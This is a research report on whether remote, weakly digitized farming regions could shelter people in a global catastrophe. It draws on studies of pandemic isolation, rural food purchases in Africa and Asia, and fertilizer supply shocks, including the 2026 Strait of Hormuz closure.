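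Being an island seems to be what matters. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 countries over 2020 and 2021. Islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 in other countries. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. The island effect weakened after adjustment for corruption, so competent government probably explains part of it.

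A land border can be closed too, though this takes effort. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) gives Western Australia and China as examples. By mid-January 2022, Western Australia had 49 official cases per 100,000 people, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales. China has land borders with 14 countries, and when two migrants brought the virus across from Myanmar, Chinese officials tested more than 280,000 local people.

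In a typical farming district with a road through it, the weekly market draws people from dozens of villages, along with traders from town. Lorries bring in fertilizer and carry out grain. Young men leave for work in the dry season and come back to plant. In a crisis they come back all at once, as millions of Indian migrant workers did when the country locked down in March 2020. There is no port to close, and usually nobody has the authority or staff to guard every footpath. Traders could carry an infection from Monrovia to Miller Hill, Aaron Moore's village in Liberia, within days.

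### Where the refuge rankings point

*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states, all with more than 250,000 people, as potential refuges in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The comparison left out how quickly each country could close its borders, which is a large omission given what happened in Samoa. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), by the same researchers, combined 14 indices and found the same top three, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58.

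COVID-19 deaths matched the top of the list better than the rest. Baum and Adams give estimated deaths per 100,000 people up to January 2022 of about 11 in Australia, 1.5 in New Zealand and 18 in Iceland, compared with 299 in the United States. But Trinidad and Tobago, also in the top ten, had about 340.

*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, by Turchin and Green, compares 15 islands. Their ideal island is thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, off the shipping lanes and preferably without an airport. It has 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, fertile land, its own energy, a harbour, and hills high enough to escape a tsunami. They favour Kerguelen, a French possession in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a scientific station and 3,000 sheep. The round trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days.

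Neither approach treats a lack of computers as an advantage in itself. Boyd and Wilson want to preserve a technological civilization, so a country scores higher for having one. Turchin and Green do value some things that go with low technology, and worry that Arctic peoples will lose the skills to survive alone if they come to depend on rifles and motor boats. But they look to large islands with educated populations, such as New Zealand and Japan, to rebuild civilization.

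*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on which regions would cope best with different catastrophes, gives the clearest answer. It finds that low reliance on digital technology helps if the grid fails, but that the places that do well in a pandemic have good hospitals, disease surveillance, communications and borders they can close. The review also says that subsistence farmers and small remote communities may be resilient, though the Amazonian evidence is a reason not to rely on that.

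None of these rankings includes an inland farming district. The closest entry is Turchin and Green's for North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, whose people try to kill anyone who lands. The islanders, and the other uncontacted peoples whom Beckstead counts as accidental refuges, have an advantage over everyone else because their borders are already closed, so they need no warning.

### Could villages cut themselves off?

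Remote villages can block their roads during a pandemic, but it is hard for them to stay isolated. RAND's researchers expected some communities to block roads once they understood the danger, and many tried in 2020. The Tsimane blockaded roads, but few kept up their isolation for long, because they needed to trade and because miners, loggers and truck drivers kept coming.

Halving trips to town does almost nothing to protect a village. As a rough calculation, suppose a village has 100 people aged ten or over. The Tsimane go to town on about 4 percent of days, so on an average day four of these villagers are there. In the model, a day in town at the epidemic's peak carries a 5 percent risk of infection, so someone brings the virus home about once every five days. If the villagers halve their trips, it arrives about every ten days, but one arrival is enough to start an outbreak. If they cut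 trips by 90 percent, it arrives about every 50 days, and the village might avoid infection during the town's two-month wave.

Kraft and colleagues found that cutting only travel to town, or only travel between villages, barely changed the total number of infections. Cutting both by 90 percent at the same time made the epidemic last about twice as long and reduced infections by about 15 percent. Halving the chance of infection at each contact worked much better, reducing the share of people who caught the virus from 81 percent to 35 percent.

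By the end of April 2020, about six weeks after the first reported case in the Peruvian Amazon, more than a third of the communities Takasaki and colleagues surveyed already had a case. A village that needed a month to hear the news, believe it and agree on a roadblock would often have been too late. About a quarter of the communities had no internet, mobile phone or radio, and survey teams could reach some of these communities only by finding their residents at city ports and markets. A warning would have reached them through someone travelling by boat, who might also have been carrying the virus.

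Places with a radiophone took more precautions early on, apparently because leaders heard the news first and could organize everyone else. Low digitization clearly did harm here, and one shared radio partly fixes the problem. The study also recommends digital payments, so that people can receive aid without travelling.

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* models border closure and finds it worth planning for. But a government would have to act before it knew much about the disease, and even a well-organized one should assume a fairly high chance of closing too late. In 2009, parts of Australia had trouble detecting pandemic influenza in its early stages. An attacker who released a disease in several places at once would leave governments even less time.

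American Samoa kept influenza out for more than a year. During COVID-19, half of island countries banned arrivals from all regions for about 160 days or more, and a quarter for at least 418. A village would therefore need to plan its food supply for five months to well over a year of isolation.

An average person needs about 2,100 kilocalories a day, the energy in just under 0.6 kilograms of maize. A family of six living on maize alone would eat about 1.3 tonnes a year. Masozi Takondwa Moyo, the Malawian farmer with five children, harvested 20 bags of maize in her good year. If these were standard 50-kilogram bags, they would feed six people for about nine months. The five bags from her drought year would last ten weeks. A household that normally buys part of its food would run out sooner, and a village that closed its road just before the harvest would run short almost at once.

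The Tsimane are better placed than most to isolate themselves, since they grow manioc, plantain and rice, and also fish and hunt. Many families keep a second house near their fields, where they could live apart from the village. If the Tsimane could not stay isolated, a maize-growing district with one harvest a year would find it harder.

But COVID-19 may have been too mild to be a fair test. Kraft and colleagues concede that people might isolate much more effectively if the threat seemed dire enough. During Ebola outbreaks, central African communities have banned travel in and out, abandoned the worst-hit places and stopped holding large funerals. A disease that killed a third of its victims would surely lead to stricter roadblocks than COVID-19 did, and more villages would keep the disease out.

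We can only guess how many remote communities would escape a pandemic. In 1918, about 19 percent of Alaskan communities escaped influenza, but they had far less traffic than most rural places have now. If a similar share escaped today, humanity would easily survive, but most residents of weakly digitized regions would still be exposed.

### Clinics and disease surveillance

Once a disease arrives, survival depends partly on care, which is poor in weakly digitized regions. Only 19 percent of the Peruvian river communities had a health facility, and those facilities were generally short of staff and supplies. In Condorcanqui, fewer than 8 percent of people had access to drinking water, which makes handwashing difficult. If most of a village falls ill in the same two weeks, there may be too few healthy people to fetch water, cook or harvest the crop.

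The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Jehn and colleagues report that it predicted excess deaths from COVID-19 fairly well, especially outside islands, and that African countries score as highly vulnerable. Islands often did well despite poor scores, because a closed border can make up for a weak health service. A landlocked district has neither a closed border nor a strong health service.

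Weak disease surveillance also gives everyone less warning. If a new disease starts somewhere with few laboratories, it can spread for weeks before anyone identifies it, and the neighbouring districts will suffer first.

Few governments in these regions have planned for AI's part in a pandemic. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, covered 141 countries in the Global South shortly before the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Only 27 percent had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. That omission probably matters less than a lack of laboratories. NTI recommends both investing in public health and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to obtain the material for a weapon.

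The benefit of isolation also depends on health care. Tasmania gained from delay because the influenza that arrived was milder, though nobody knows quite why. Unless a disease becomes milder, a village that isolates itself is mostly waiting for a vaccine or treatment, and it may wait much longer than a city would. Some COVID-19 vaccines needed storage at minus 80 degrees Celsius, which is hard to arrange without reliable power. Fear and poor public information also made most Tsimane reluctant to be vaccinated, and few had received any COVID-19 vaccine three years into the pandemic.

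## How much of their food do subsistence farmers buy?

Most rural families in the surveyed countries buy a large part of their food. A village that closes its road in a pandemic, or whose traders stop coming, has to live on what its own people grow. During COVID-19, many people in African policy debates wrongly assumed that rural families bought so little food that rising prices would hardly affect them, and that they could live on their own harvests until the crisis passed.

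*The importance and determinants of purchases in rural food consumption in Africa* (Dzanku, Liverpool-Tasie and Reardon, 2024) found that rural households in seven African countries bought an average of 58 percent of their food, measured by value. The study combined national surveys, mostly from 2010 to 2020, with about 65,000 observations, many of them repeat visits to the same families. Families reported what they had eaten and whether they had bought it, grown it or received it as a gift or payment. The study valued home-grown food and gifts at local market prices.

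| Share bought, percent of value | All seven countries | Ghana, Nigeria (richest) | Tanzania, Uganda | Ethiopia, Malawi, Niger (poorest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All food | 58 | 72 | 51 | 44 |
| Cereals | 51 | 68 | 55 | 29 |
| Roots and tubers | 51 | 58 | 27 | 56 |
| Beans and other pulses | 61 | 75 | 45 | 53 |
| Edible oils | 79 | 88 | 96 | 60 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 74 | 78 | 54 | 79 |
| Meat, fish, milk and eggs | 72 | 87 | 77 | 52 |

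The cereals row matters most in a disaster because people can live for a long time on grain but not on vegetables. On average, families in the three poorest countries grew most of their own cereals, but the share they bought ranged from 25 percent in Ethiopia to 37 percent in Malawi and 56 percent in Niger. Niger is about as poor as Malawi, yet its rural families bought 70 percent of all their food, probably because farming conditions there are so bad. The share of cereals that families bought also rose over time, from 28 percent in 2011 to 44 percent in 2019 in Malawi, and from 20 percent in 2012 to 32 percent in 2019 in Ethiopia.

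These surveys cover everyone in the countryside, including shopkeepers and landless labourers, so they probably overstate the share of their food that farmers buy. But even families with more land per person than average bought between 32 percent (in Ethiopia) and 67 percent (in Niger) of their food.

Other estimates are similar. *Analysis of food demand and supply across the rural–urban continuum* (Dolislager, Holleman and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, used data on 78,754 urban and rural households in 11 African countries. The rural families bought about 56 percent of their food by value and grew a little over a third, with gifts making up most of the rest. *Patterns of household food consumption across food groups and sources*, by the University of Washington research group EPAR, puts the share that rural households buy at about 65 percent across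 16 African countries. All three studies relied heavily on the World Bank's household surveys, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were independent.

### Value, calories and "food availability"

Measuring bought food by its value can overstate how much a family needs the market. Suppose a family grows maize that supplies 80 percent of its calories, and buys the other 20 percent as cooking oil, sugar and dried fish, which cost four times as much per calorie as maize. Bought food then makes up half the value of its diet, but the family would lose only a fifth of its calories if the market closed.

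A survey that counts calories is therefore more useful here. *Rural food security, subsistence agriculture, and seasonality* (Sibhatu and Qaim, 2017) analysed a national survey of 10,322 rural households in Ethiopia, with interviews in every month from July 2010 to June 2011. Families grew 58 percent of their calories and bought 42 percent. Dzanku and colleagues found that rural Ethiopians bought 39 percent of their food by value, so the expected gap between the two measures does not appear. The surveys covered different years and used different methods, so it is safest to read both figures as about 40 percent.

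Survey results also depend on the month of the interview. Home-grown food supplied 65 percent of Ethiopian families' calories in December, after the main harvest, but only 44 percent in June.

In *Drivers of household food availability in sub-Saharan Africa*, Frelat, Lopez-Ridaura and colleagues (2016) studied 13,567 farm households at 93 sites in 17 countries and found that crops provided 60 percent of "food availability". That figure includes crops the families sold, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence above. For each family, they added the calories it ate from its own crops and animal products to the calories of the local staple it could have bought with all its income, from farming and other work. They then divided the total by 365 days and by the number of people in the household, adjusted for age and sex.

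Under this method, a farmer who sells 50 dollars' worth of coffee where maize costs 25 cents a kilo is counted as having 200 kilos of maize, nearly enough to feed an average person for a year. The 60 percent therefore shows how much a family's livelihood depends on its crops, but does not directly measure where its meals come from. Food crops that families grew and ate made up 45 percent of food availability among those with too little food, and 22 percent among those with more than enough. The method also overestimates how much people eat, as Frelat and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody spends every dollar on maize. The sites were places where six research projects happened to be working, so the results do not represent whole countries.

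### Why farmers buy food

Some subsistence farmers buy food partly because they have too little land. Ethiopian families with less than the average amount of land per person bought 45 percent of their food, compared with 32 percent for those with more. In the other six countries the gap was mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points, so land is only part of the explanation. In Malawi, Masozi Takondwa Moyo's half-acre (about 0.2 hectares) doesn't produce enough maize to last her family a year, even after a good harvest.

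Frelat and colleagues estimated that in crowded areas with good markets, about 0.4 hectares could support a household that eats as much as 4.4 adult men, but only if the household grew valuable crops on part of the land and bought staples with the proceeds. Where markets were poor, families needed more land or more animals.

**The hungry season.** Many places have one main harvest a year, and the hungry season is the period before it, when last year's grain is running out. In the 2019 survey, families in the drier parts of Malawi bought 58 percent of their food by value in the harvest season and 76 percent in the hungry season. Buying doesn't fully make up for the shortage. Ethiopians ate least in July, about 2,350 kilocalories per person a day, compared with an average of 2,559 over the year. EPAR reports that about 3.5 million people in Malawi are chronically short of food, by the World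 Food Programme's estimate, and that the number rises between harvests. Families there have few ways of storing grain.

Some families sell grain straight after the harvest, when everyone else is selling and prices are low, because they have debts or school fees to pay. Months later they buy grain back at a higher price. A farmer who sells three bags at 15 dollars each and buys three back at 25 dollars each has in effect borrowed 45 dollars and repaid 75. Economists call these forced sales. Dzanku and colleagues mention forced sales but did not test for them, and their data can't show how common they are.

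Land planted with cash crops such as coffee or sugarcane doesn't feed the family directly, but the family may still eat well. Kennedy and Cogill found in 1988 that sugarcane farmers, who bought food, were better nourished than subsistence farmers. In Niger, families who sold an above-average share of their harvest bought 88 percent of their food, compared with 69 percent for other families.

**Wages and small businesses.** Work off the farm supplies about 43 percent of rural income in the seven countries. In Uganda, families who relied on it more than average bought 61 percent of their food, and the rest bought 38 percent. It is hard to tell whether off-farm work leads families to buy more food, since people who run short of grain also look for work. In rural Ethiopia, off-farm earnings paid for about 22 percent of the calories people ate, and mattered most from June to August, when families'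 own stocks were lowest.

The reason a family buys food affects how well it could cope without a market. A coffee grower with two hectares can plant maize next season if she has seed, though she still has to get through the months before harvest. A family with a fifth of a hectare can't grow enough to replace what it buys. A family that lives partly on wages from town would lose the food it buys and the means to pay for it at about the same time. How families pay also matters, especially where they use mobile money.

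### Net food buyers

A net food buyer is a household that buys more food than it sells, even if it farms. Higher food prices hurt net buyers and help net sellers. In 1976 the economist John Mellor argued that many small farmers in India were net buyers, as were landless labourers, so higher prices hurt the rural poor and helped only the minority with a surplus to sell. Later researchers found much the same in Africa.

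Counting net buyers requires survey data on sales and purchases in matching units, which few surveys record well. The data from Frelat and colleagues allow a rough range. Almost 80 percent of their households did not eat enough home-grown crops to cover their energy needs, but some of these sold enough grain, milk or meat to be net sellers overall, so 80 percent is probably too high. The study also classed 37 percent of households as food insecure because their potential food supply fell below 2,500 kilocalories a day per adult man or equivalent. Those households had to buy more food than they sold or go hungry. The share of net buyers among these farm households is therefore probably between 40 and 80 percent.

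Even an accurate count of net buyers by value would miss some farmers who depend on bought staples. Aaron Moore, the Liberian vegetable farmer, may well sell more food by value than he buys, which would make him a net seller. But his peppers and cucumbers contain very few calories, and if traders stopped coming to Miller Hill, he would have no way to exchange them for rice. For catastrophe planning, it makes more sense to count net buyers in calories of staple food.

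### Who depends least on markets?

*Food Sourcing and Diets*, the broadest of these studies, covers 1,105,681 households in 45 low- and middle-income countries, representing 2.8 billion people. It found that markets were the main source of food even for extremely poor rural households and those that farm mainly for themselves. The study counted food groups, such as cereals, vegetables or eggs, rather than calories. A household can buy and grow food from the same group, so the shares bought and grown can add up to more than 100 percent.

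The table gives *Food Sourcing and Diets* figures for the poorest third of rural households in eight countries.

| Country and survey year | Food groups that families bought (percent) | Food groups that families grew (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Angola, 2018 | 33 | 71 |
| Timor-Leste, 2008 | 44 | 83 |
| Kiribati, 2019 | 49 | 49 |
| Burkina Faso, 2018 | 57 | 58 |
| Bhutan, 2012 | 62 | 56 |
| Ethiopia, 2019 | 63 | 56 |
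| Myanmar, 2015 | 87 | 20 |
| India, 2022 | 95 | 15 |

Reliance on purchased food varies across South Asia. Poor families in the hills of Bhutan, at least in 2012, looked much like poor families in Ethiopia, while poor rural Indians bought nearly every kind of food they ate. They may not have bought most of their calories, since this measure counts one purchased egg the same as a sack of home-grown rice. But the finding suggests that self-sufficient villages are rare in rural India, where several hundred million people live.

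In Africa, the least market-dependent people live mostly in the east and south, especially in remote grain-growing parts of Ethiopia and Malawi. Dolislager and colleagues found the lowest share of food bought, 38 percent, in parts of Malawi more than two hours' travel from any town. In Mali, Nigeria, Benin and Togo, however, families more than two hours from a town bought a larger share than those slightly closer in. Dolislager and colleagues suggest this is because remote farmers are poorer, have worse harvests to make up for, and rely on relatives who migrate for work. Of these five results, only Mali's deserves much weight, because it comes from 562 households, compared with 72 in Malawi, 38 in Nigeria, 24 in Togo and 12 in Benin.

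The evidence is mixed on whether the poorest families grow the largest share of their own food. Poor rural households in the 11 countries grew a slightly larger share than average, 36 to 40 percent by value. But in Ethiopia the severely undernourished, who ate less than 1,500 kilocalories a day, got a smaller share of their calories from their own fields than better-fed families did. Sibhatu and Qaim suspect that these families have the least land, though they had no data on farm size. The people best placed to feed themselves are probably farmers with a fair amount of land and poor access to towns, who are not usually the poorest.

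About 20 percent of the households that Frelat and colleagues studied ate enough of their own crops to cover their energy needs. If the same were true of the roughly 700 million rural people in sub-Saharan Africa, that would be about 140 million people, which is probably too high because many rural people don't farm. Only 4 percent of the households sold no crops or animal products. That would be fewer than 30 million people, some of whom would still buy food with wages. Parts of Asia and the Pacific would add to both numbers, but both would still be small fractions of the two billion or more people who live on small farms.

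### Imported wheat, rice and oil

Most of the food that rural Africans buy comes from farmers elsewhere in their own country. Imports made up 15 percent of Africa's supply of staple foods in 2020 and 14 percent of Asia's, according to Dolislager and colleagues. These shares appear to be by weight, and cassava and yams are mostly water, so imports probably provide a larger share of the calories Africa gets from staples. A village that lost its link to world trade could still buy grain if lorries could reach it from a district with a surplus.

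Cooking oil is the big exception. Africa imported 62 percent of its fats and oils, and Asia imported 38 percent. Rural Tanzanians and Ugandans buy 96 percent of their edible oil, so a closed port would affect their cooking fairly quickly.

Some countries depend just as heavily on imports for their wheat, but people in towns and richer households eat most of it. Nigeria imports 95 percent of its wheat and Burkina Faso 84 percent. In Burkina Faso, townspeople make up 22 percent of the population but eat 63 percent of the wheat, while the poorest third of rural households eat about 1 percent. Consumption is more even in Nigeria, though townspeople still eat more wheat per person than rural people do.

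The imported share of rice is harder to determine. Dolislager and colleagues give two figures for Nigeria, 14 and 7 percent. Their figures for Burkina Faso, 23 and 70 percent, are too far apart to be much use. In both countries, imported rice goes disproportionately to towns. Nigeria's urban households are 24 percent of the population but eat 47 percent of the country's imported rice.

If shipping stopped, the loss of bread would barely affect poor farming families. But townspeople who could no longer get imported wheat and rice would buy local maize, millet and sorghum instead. Townspeople generally have more money than villagers, so prices would rise in the countryside too, and families who run out of their own grain in the hungry season would have to pay those prices.

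## What happens to smallholder harvests when fertilizer stops arriving?

The price of local grain in such a crisis would also depend on how much farmers could grow, which depends partly on fertilizer. Fertilizer usually travels much further than grain. Most of the fertilizer African farmers use arrives by sea, much of it from factories that run on natural gas. An AI-driven catastrophe could stop supplies at the factory, at the port or on the road. Three recent shocks show what happens to harvests when part of the supply fails.

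### From natural gas to urea

Nitrogen is the nutrient that most often limits cereal yields. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, but cereals can't use it in that form. Fertilizer factories use steam to strip hydrogen out of natural gas, then combine the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air at high temperature and pressure. This makes ammonia, the starting point for nearly all nitrogen fertilizer. Most factories then turn the ammonia into urea, white granules that are 46 percent nitrogen by weight.

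Natural gas is the raw material for ammonia and the main source of energy for making it, so production is cheapest where gas is cheap. New plants are also expensive and take years to build. IFPRI's *The Iran war’s impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* explains that these factors concentrate exports in a few countries. Between 2023 and 2025, the Gulf supplied 36 percent of the world's urea exports and 29 percent of its ammonia exports.

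China makes most of its ammonia from coal and could export more, but its government limits sales abroad to keep prices low at home. Its urea exports fell from 5 or 6 million tonnes in 2021 to 0.26 million in 2024, according to IFPRI. The Institute for Security Studies' *Hormuz exposes Africa’s fertiliser structural risk* notes that Nigeria, Egypt and Algeria dominate Africa's urea production, but most of the continent's new capacity serves buyers elsewhere.

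Phosphate, the second main nutrient, comes from mined rock, which factories treat with sulfuric acid. The sulfur for the acid is largely a by-product of oil and gas refining, and the Gulf supplies close to half of the sulfur traded worldwide. A shutdown in the Gulf therefore affects phosphate factories even in countries with plenty of rock, such as Morocco.

African farmers apply about 18 kilograms of nutrients per hectare on average, according to a 2024 summit declaration that IFPRI cites. South Asian farmers apply roughly ten times as much, well over 150 kilograms per hectare of arable land, according to World Bank figures. Sub-Saharan Africa imports about 80 percent of the fertilizer it uses (Fertilizer Daily, 2026).

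In South Asia, Sri Lanka and Nepal import nearly all their chemical fertilizer, while India made about four-fifths of its urea at home in 2023–24. But Indian factories rely heavily on imported gas, and India had announced production cuts by April 2026. Nearly two-thirds of India's nitrogen fertilizer imports come from the Gulf, according to a World Trade Organization report summarized by the trade publication Just Food.

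### What a missing bag costs

The grain lost per hectare in one season equals the kilograms of nitrogen not applied to that hectare multiplied by the grain each kilogram would have added.

The economists Thom Jayne and Shahidur Rashid reviewed farm surveys in 2013 and found that African maize farmers gained roughly 8 to 24 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen. In the late 1990s, the agronomist Achim Dobermann and colleagues measured 179 irrigated rice farms in six Asian countries. Those farmers applied about 117 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and gained between 11 and 12 kilograms of rice per kilogram of nitrogen.

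| | Average African maize plot | Heavily fertilized Asian rice plot |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen applied per hectare | 18 kg | 117 kg |
| Grain gained per kg of nitrogen | 16 kg | 11.5 kg |
| Grain lost per hectare with no nitrogen | 288 kg | 1,346 kg |
| Usual harvest per hectare, roughly | 2,000 kg | 5,000 kg |
| Share of harvest lost | 14 percent | 27 percent |

When fertilizer stops arriving, the rice farmer loses almost five times as much grain per hectare as the maize farmer, and about twice as large a share of the harvest. The maize farmer gets more grain from each kilogram of fertilizer but uses far less of it, and a farmer who uses none loses no grain.

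The maize figure is probably too high for the average plot, because it treats all 18 kilograms as nitrogen when some is phosphate or potash. The loss would range from 144 kilograms on poor soil to 432 on responsive soil.

The formula works for a complete cut-off but overstates the loss from a small reduction on the rice plot. The first kilograms of nitrogen on a hectare raise the yield most and the last ones add little, so a rice farmer who cuts back by a fifth would lose much less than a fifth of 1,346 kilograms.

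Some families would feel these losses badly, even though they look small next to a famine. Malawi's subsidy programme has in recent years sold poor households two 50-kilogram bags at a reduced price, one of urea and one of a mixed fertilizer that is 23 percent nitrogen. Together they contain 34.5 kilograms of nitrogen, which at the middle rate adds 552 kilograms of maize. For a family of six living on maize, that is about five months of food, or two and a half months at the lowest rate.

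### Sri Lanka's ban

Sri Lanka came close to a national test of farming without chemical fertilizer. In spring 2021 the government banned imports of chemical fertilizers and pesticides, citing health and environmental reasons, though the country was also short of foreign currency. The government lifted the ban in late November, after many farmers had sown the main rice crop.

According to the national statistics office, the main harvest fell 37 percent, from 3.06 million tonnes in 2020/21 to 1.93 million in 2021/22. Farmers sowed nearly the usual area, so almost all of the loss was in yield, which fell from more than 4 tonnes per hectare to less than 3. These are measured harvests, but they only allow a comparison between the two years, not with farmers who kept their fertilizer.

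The drop was larger than the 27 percent in the worked example. Sri Lankan farmers lost phosphate, potash and pesticides along with nitrogen, and by early 2022 a currency crisis was making fuel scarce too. The ban wasn't the only cause, but it probably explains most of the fall, since farmers had planted normally but lacked fertilizer.

Fertilizer did not return when Sri Lanka lifted its ban, because the country had run out of dollars to pay for it. The 2022 rice harvest was about a third smaller than the 2021 harvest. Ted Nordhaus and Saloni Shah reported in *Foreign Policy* in March 2022 that rice prices had risen by around 50 percent and that Sri Lanka, normally self-sufficient in rice, had imported $450 million worth. Those imports prevented a famine, but in a worldwide catastrophe there might be nobody selling rice.

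### The 2022 price spike

Fertilizer prices were already rising in 2021, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed them to a peak. Urea briefly passed $900 a tonne, diammonium phosphate (the main traded phosphate fertilizer) neared $960, and potash exceeded $1,200, according to the WTO figures in Just Food. Fertilizer use in Africa fell by 25 percent that year.

In spring 2022 the African Development Bank warned that African food production could fall by at least 20 percent if nobody made up the fertilizer shortage. No drop of that size appears in the continent's cereal statistics, and IFPRI notes that average yields worldwide did not decline.

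The formula helps to explain why. At the middle rate, losing a quarter of the 18 kilograms, or 4.5 kilograms, reduces the maize harvest by 72 kilograms per hectare, which is less than 4 percent of a two-tonne crop. Rainfall changes African harvests by more than that in an ordinary year. The bank's warning was also conditional, and the bank launched an emergency programme of seed and fertilizer to prevent the outcome it had described.

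Farmers who sold grain had another cushion in 2022, because crop prices rose along with fertilizer prices and offset some of the extra cost. Farmers who bought more food than they sold had to pay more for both fertilizer and food.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war that began on 28 February 2026 cut off Gulf exporters almost immediately. Arita, Wang and Glauber (2026), in *How Fertilizer Policies Could Exacerbate Hormuz Price Shocks*, estimate that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked about 21 million tonnes of yearly urea export capacity.

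Published estimates of the fertilizer price rise range from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent, mostly because they cover different weeks. Kenety's *African food security threats spike as Iran war strangles fertiliser supplies* (2026) gave the lower figure in March. A Bloomberg report carried by the shipping site gCaptain in May gave the higher one. The WTO and the price agency Argus, whose data appear in UkrAgroConsult's *Global nitrogen fertilizer prices fall 1.5 times amid weak demand*, both found that prices peaked in April and fell steeply by June. The soil and fertilizer non-profit IFDC gives the September price in its *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #30* (2026).

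| Date (2026) | Urea price per tonne, or change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About $400 | WTO, in Just Food |
| Mid-March | Above $700, up about 40 percent (Middle East) | Kenety |
| April peak | Over $850 | WTO, in Just Food |
| April peak | $918 (Middle East) | Argus, in UkrAgroConsult |
| May | Up more than 90 percent since the war began | Bloomberg, in gCaptain |
| June | $453 | WTO, in Just Food |
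| June | $475 (Middle East) | Argus, in UkrAgroConsult |
| 22 September | $470 to $480 (Middle East) | IFDC |

These are wholesale prices at ports, and inland farmers paid more. Nyasa Times' *Middle East Conflict Sends Fertiliser Prices Soaring* reported around May that urea prices in Malawi and Mozambique had risen 36 to 58 percent in one month and were nearly 90 percent higher than a year earlier.

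High prices can stop farmers from using fertilizer long before the supply runs out. Suppose transport and traders' margins add $400 to each tonne of urea on its way to an inland village. A kilogram of nitrogen would cost the farmer about $1.74 at the pre-war price and $2.72 at the WTO's April peak. If maize sells for 25 cents a kilogram, that nitrogen would add $4 worth of grain at the middle rate of response. The return would therefore fall from 2.3 times the cost to 1.5 times. Agronomists often advise farmers to buy only if the return is at least twice the cost, to allow for bad seasons. A farmer on poor soil, who gains only 8 kilograms of maize per kilogram of nitrogen, would go from a small profit to a loss.

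Urea prices fell even though Gulf fertilizer shipments had not resumed. Other exporters sold more, China allowed some sales again, and in mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that raised hopes that shipping would reopen (Feed Planet Magazine describes the effect on the market). American airstrikes had resumed by mid-July, according to Datamar News' *WTO highlights vulnerability of Brazil and other fertilizer importers*, and the shipments were still at a standstill in late September.

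Weak demand also lowered prices, and demand was weak partly because some farmers had given up buying fertilizer. A price near its old level therefore doesn't show that fields are getting as much fertilizer as before. Urea prices fell, but phosphate was still scarce and expensive in September because of the sulfur shortage, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026).

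FAO estimates that world fertilizer trade was 20 to 25 percent smaller from January to April 2026 than a year earlier. By September, IFPRI put the drop in nitrogen and phosphate exports at only about 9 percent, because suppliers outside the Gulf had made up part of the gap. In August the International Trade Centre, a UN agency, found that these suppliers had fully replaced the Gulf's ammonia but not its urea, according to Fertilizer Daily. The Gulf itself had not recovered. Middle East fertilizer exports had fallen by about 70 percent, a drop that Rahman (2026) reported at the end of October in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* and that EconoTimes' *Kpler Analyst Puts September Middle East Fertilizer Export Drop at 70%-75%* (2026) dates to September.

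When a strait that normally carries up to 30 percent of the world's traded fertilizer closed for months, worldwide exports fell by only about a tenth. Factories in China, the United States and elsewhere limited the drop by running at full power, with ships and banks to serve them. After a global loss of industry, no other producers could make up the shortfall.

China and Russia made the shortage worse by restricting fertilizer exports to protect their own farmers. The WTO estimated that such measures could affect up to 15 percent of world fertilizer exports, but it expected the actual reduction to be smaller because licensing rules still allow some exports. In a larger disaster, more governments would probably restrict exports, and poor importing countries would have to compete with other importers for what was left.

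### Malawi and the WTO's list

On 10 July 2026 the WTO published an analysis naming 18 economies especially exposed to a loss of Gulf nitrogen. Eight are African: Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Zimbabwe. According to EconoTimes' *WTO Finds Eight African Economies Vulnerable to Gulf Fertilizer Disruptions* (2026), the WTO listed countries whose net nitrogen imports were high relative to their consumption, using averages for 2021 to 2023, and that bought an above-average share of their imports from the Gulf.

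The list shows which countries are exposed, not how much food each would lose. Uganda and Malawi are both on it, but the economists Megan Sheahan and Christopher Barrett, who analysed surveys from around 2010 to 2012, found that about 3 percent of farming households in Uganda used chemical fertilizer, against about 77 percent in Malawi. Losing the whole supply would be a disaster in Malawi, while most farmers in Uganda would not notice.

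Malawi gets almost 60 percent of its nitrogen imports from the Gulf, according to FAO figures in the Bloomberg report. It makes no fertilizer and needs more than 400,000 tonnes a year (Mongabay 2026) for maize and for export crops such as tobacco, tea and sugar. Because it is landlocked and poor, it tends to be supplied last. Exporters outside the Gulf were favouring customers who could pay more. Yashodhan Gharat, who runs the farm charity One Acre Fund in Malawi, told Bloomberg that he worried more about whether fertilizer would come at all than about its price.

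Other rankings put different countries first. Sudan gets 54 percent of its seaborne fertilizer from the Gulf, Sri Lanka 36 percent, Tanzania 31 percent and Kenya 26 percent, according to UN Trade and Development figures quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. These figures cover all fertilizer, while Malawi's 60 percent is for nitrogen only.

### What the 2026 harvests show so far

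Farmers in southern Africa were already harvesting when the war began, as IFDC (2026) pointed out in March. They had applied fertilizer for that crop months before the Strait of Hormuz closed, so the closure did not affect that season's harvest. Malawi's 2026 harvest was better than the one before, but this is not evidence of how the closure affects yields. In East Africa, farmers in Kenya, Uganda and Burundi were more exposed because they were planting when prices jumped.

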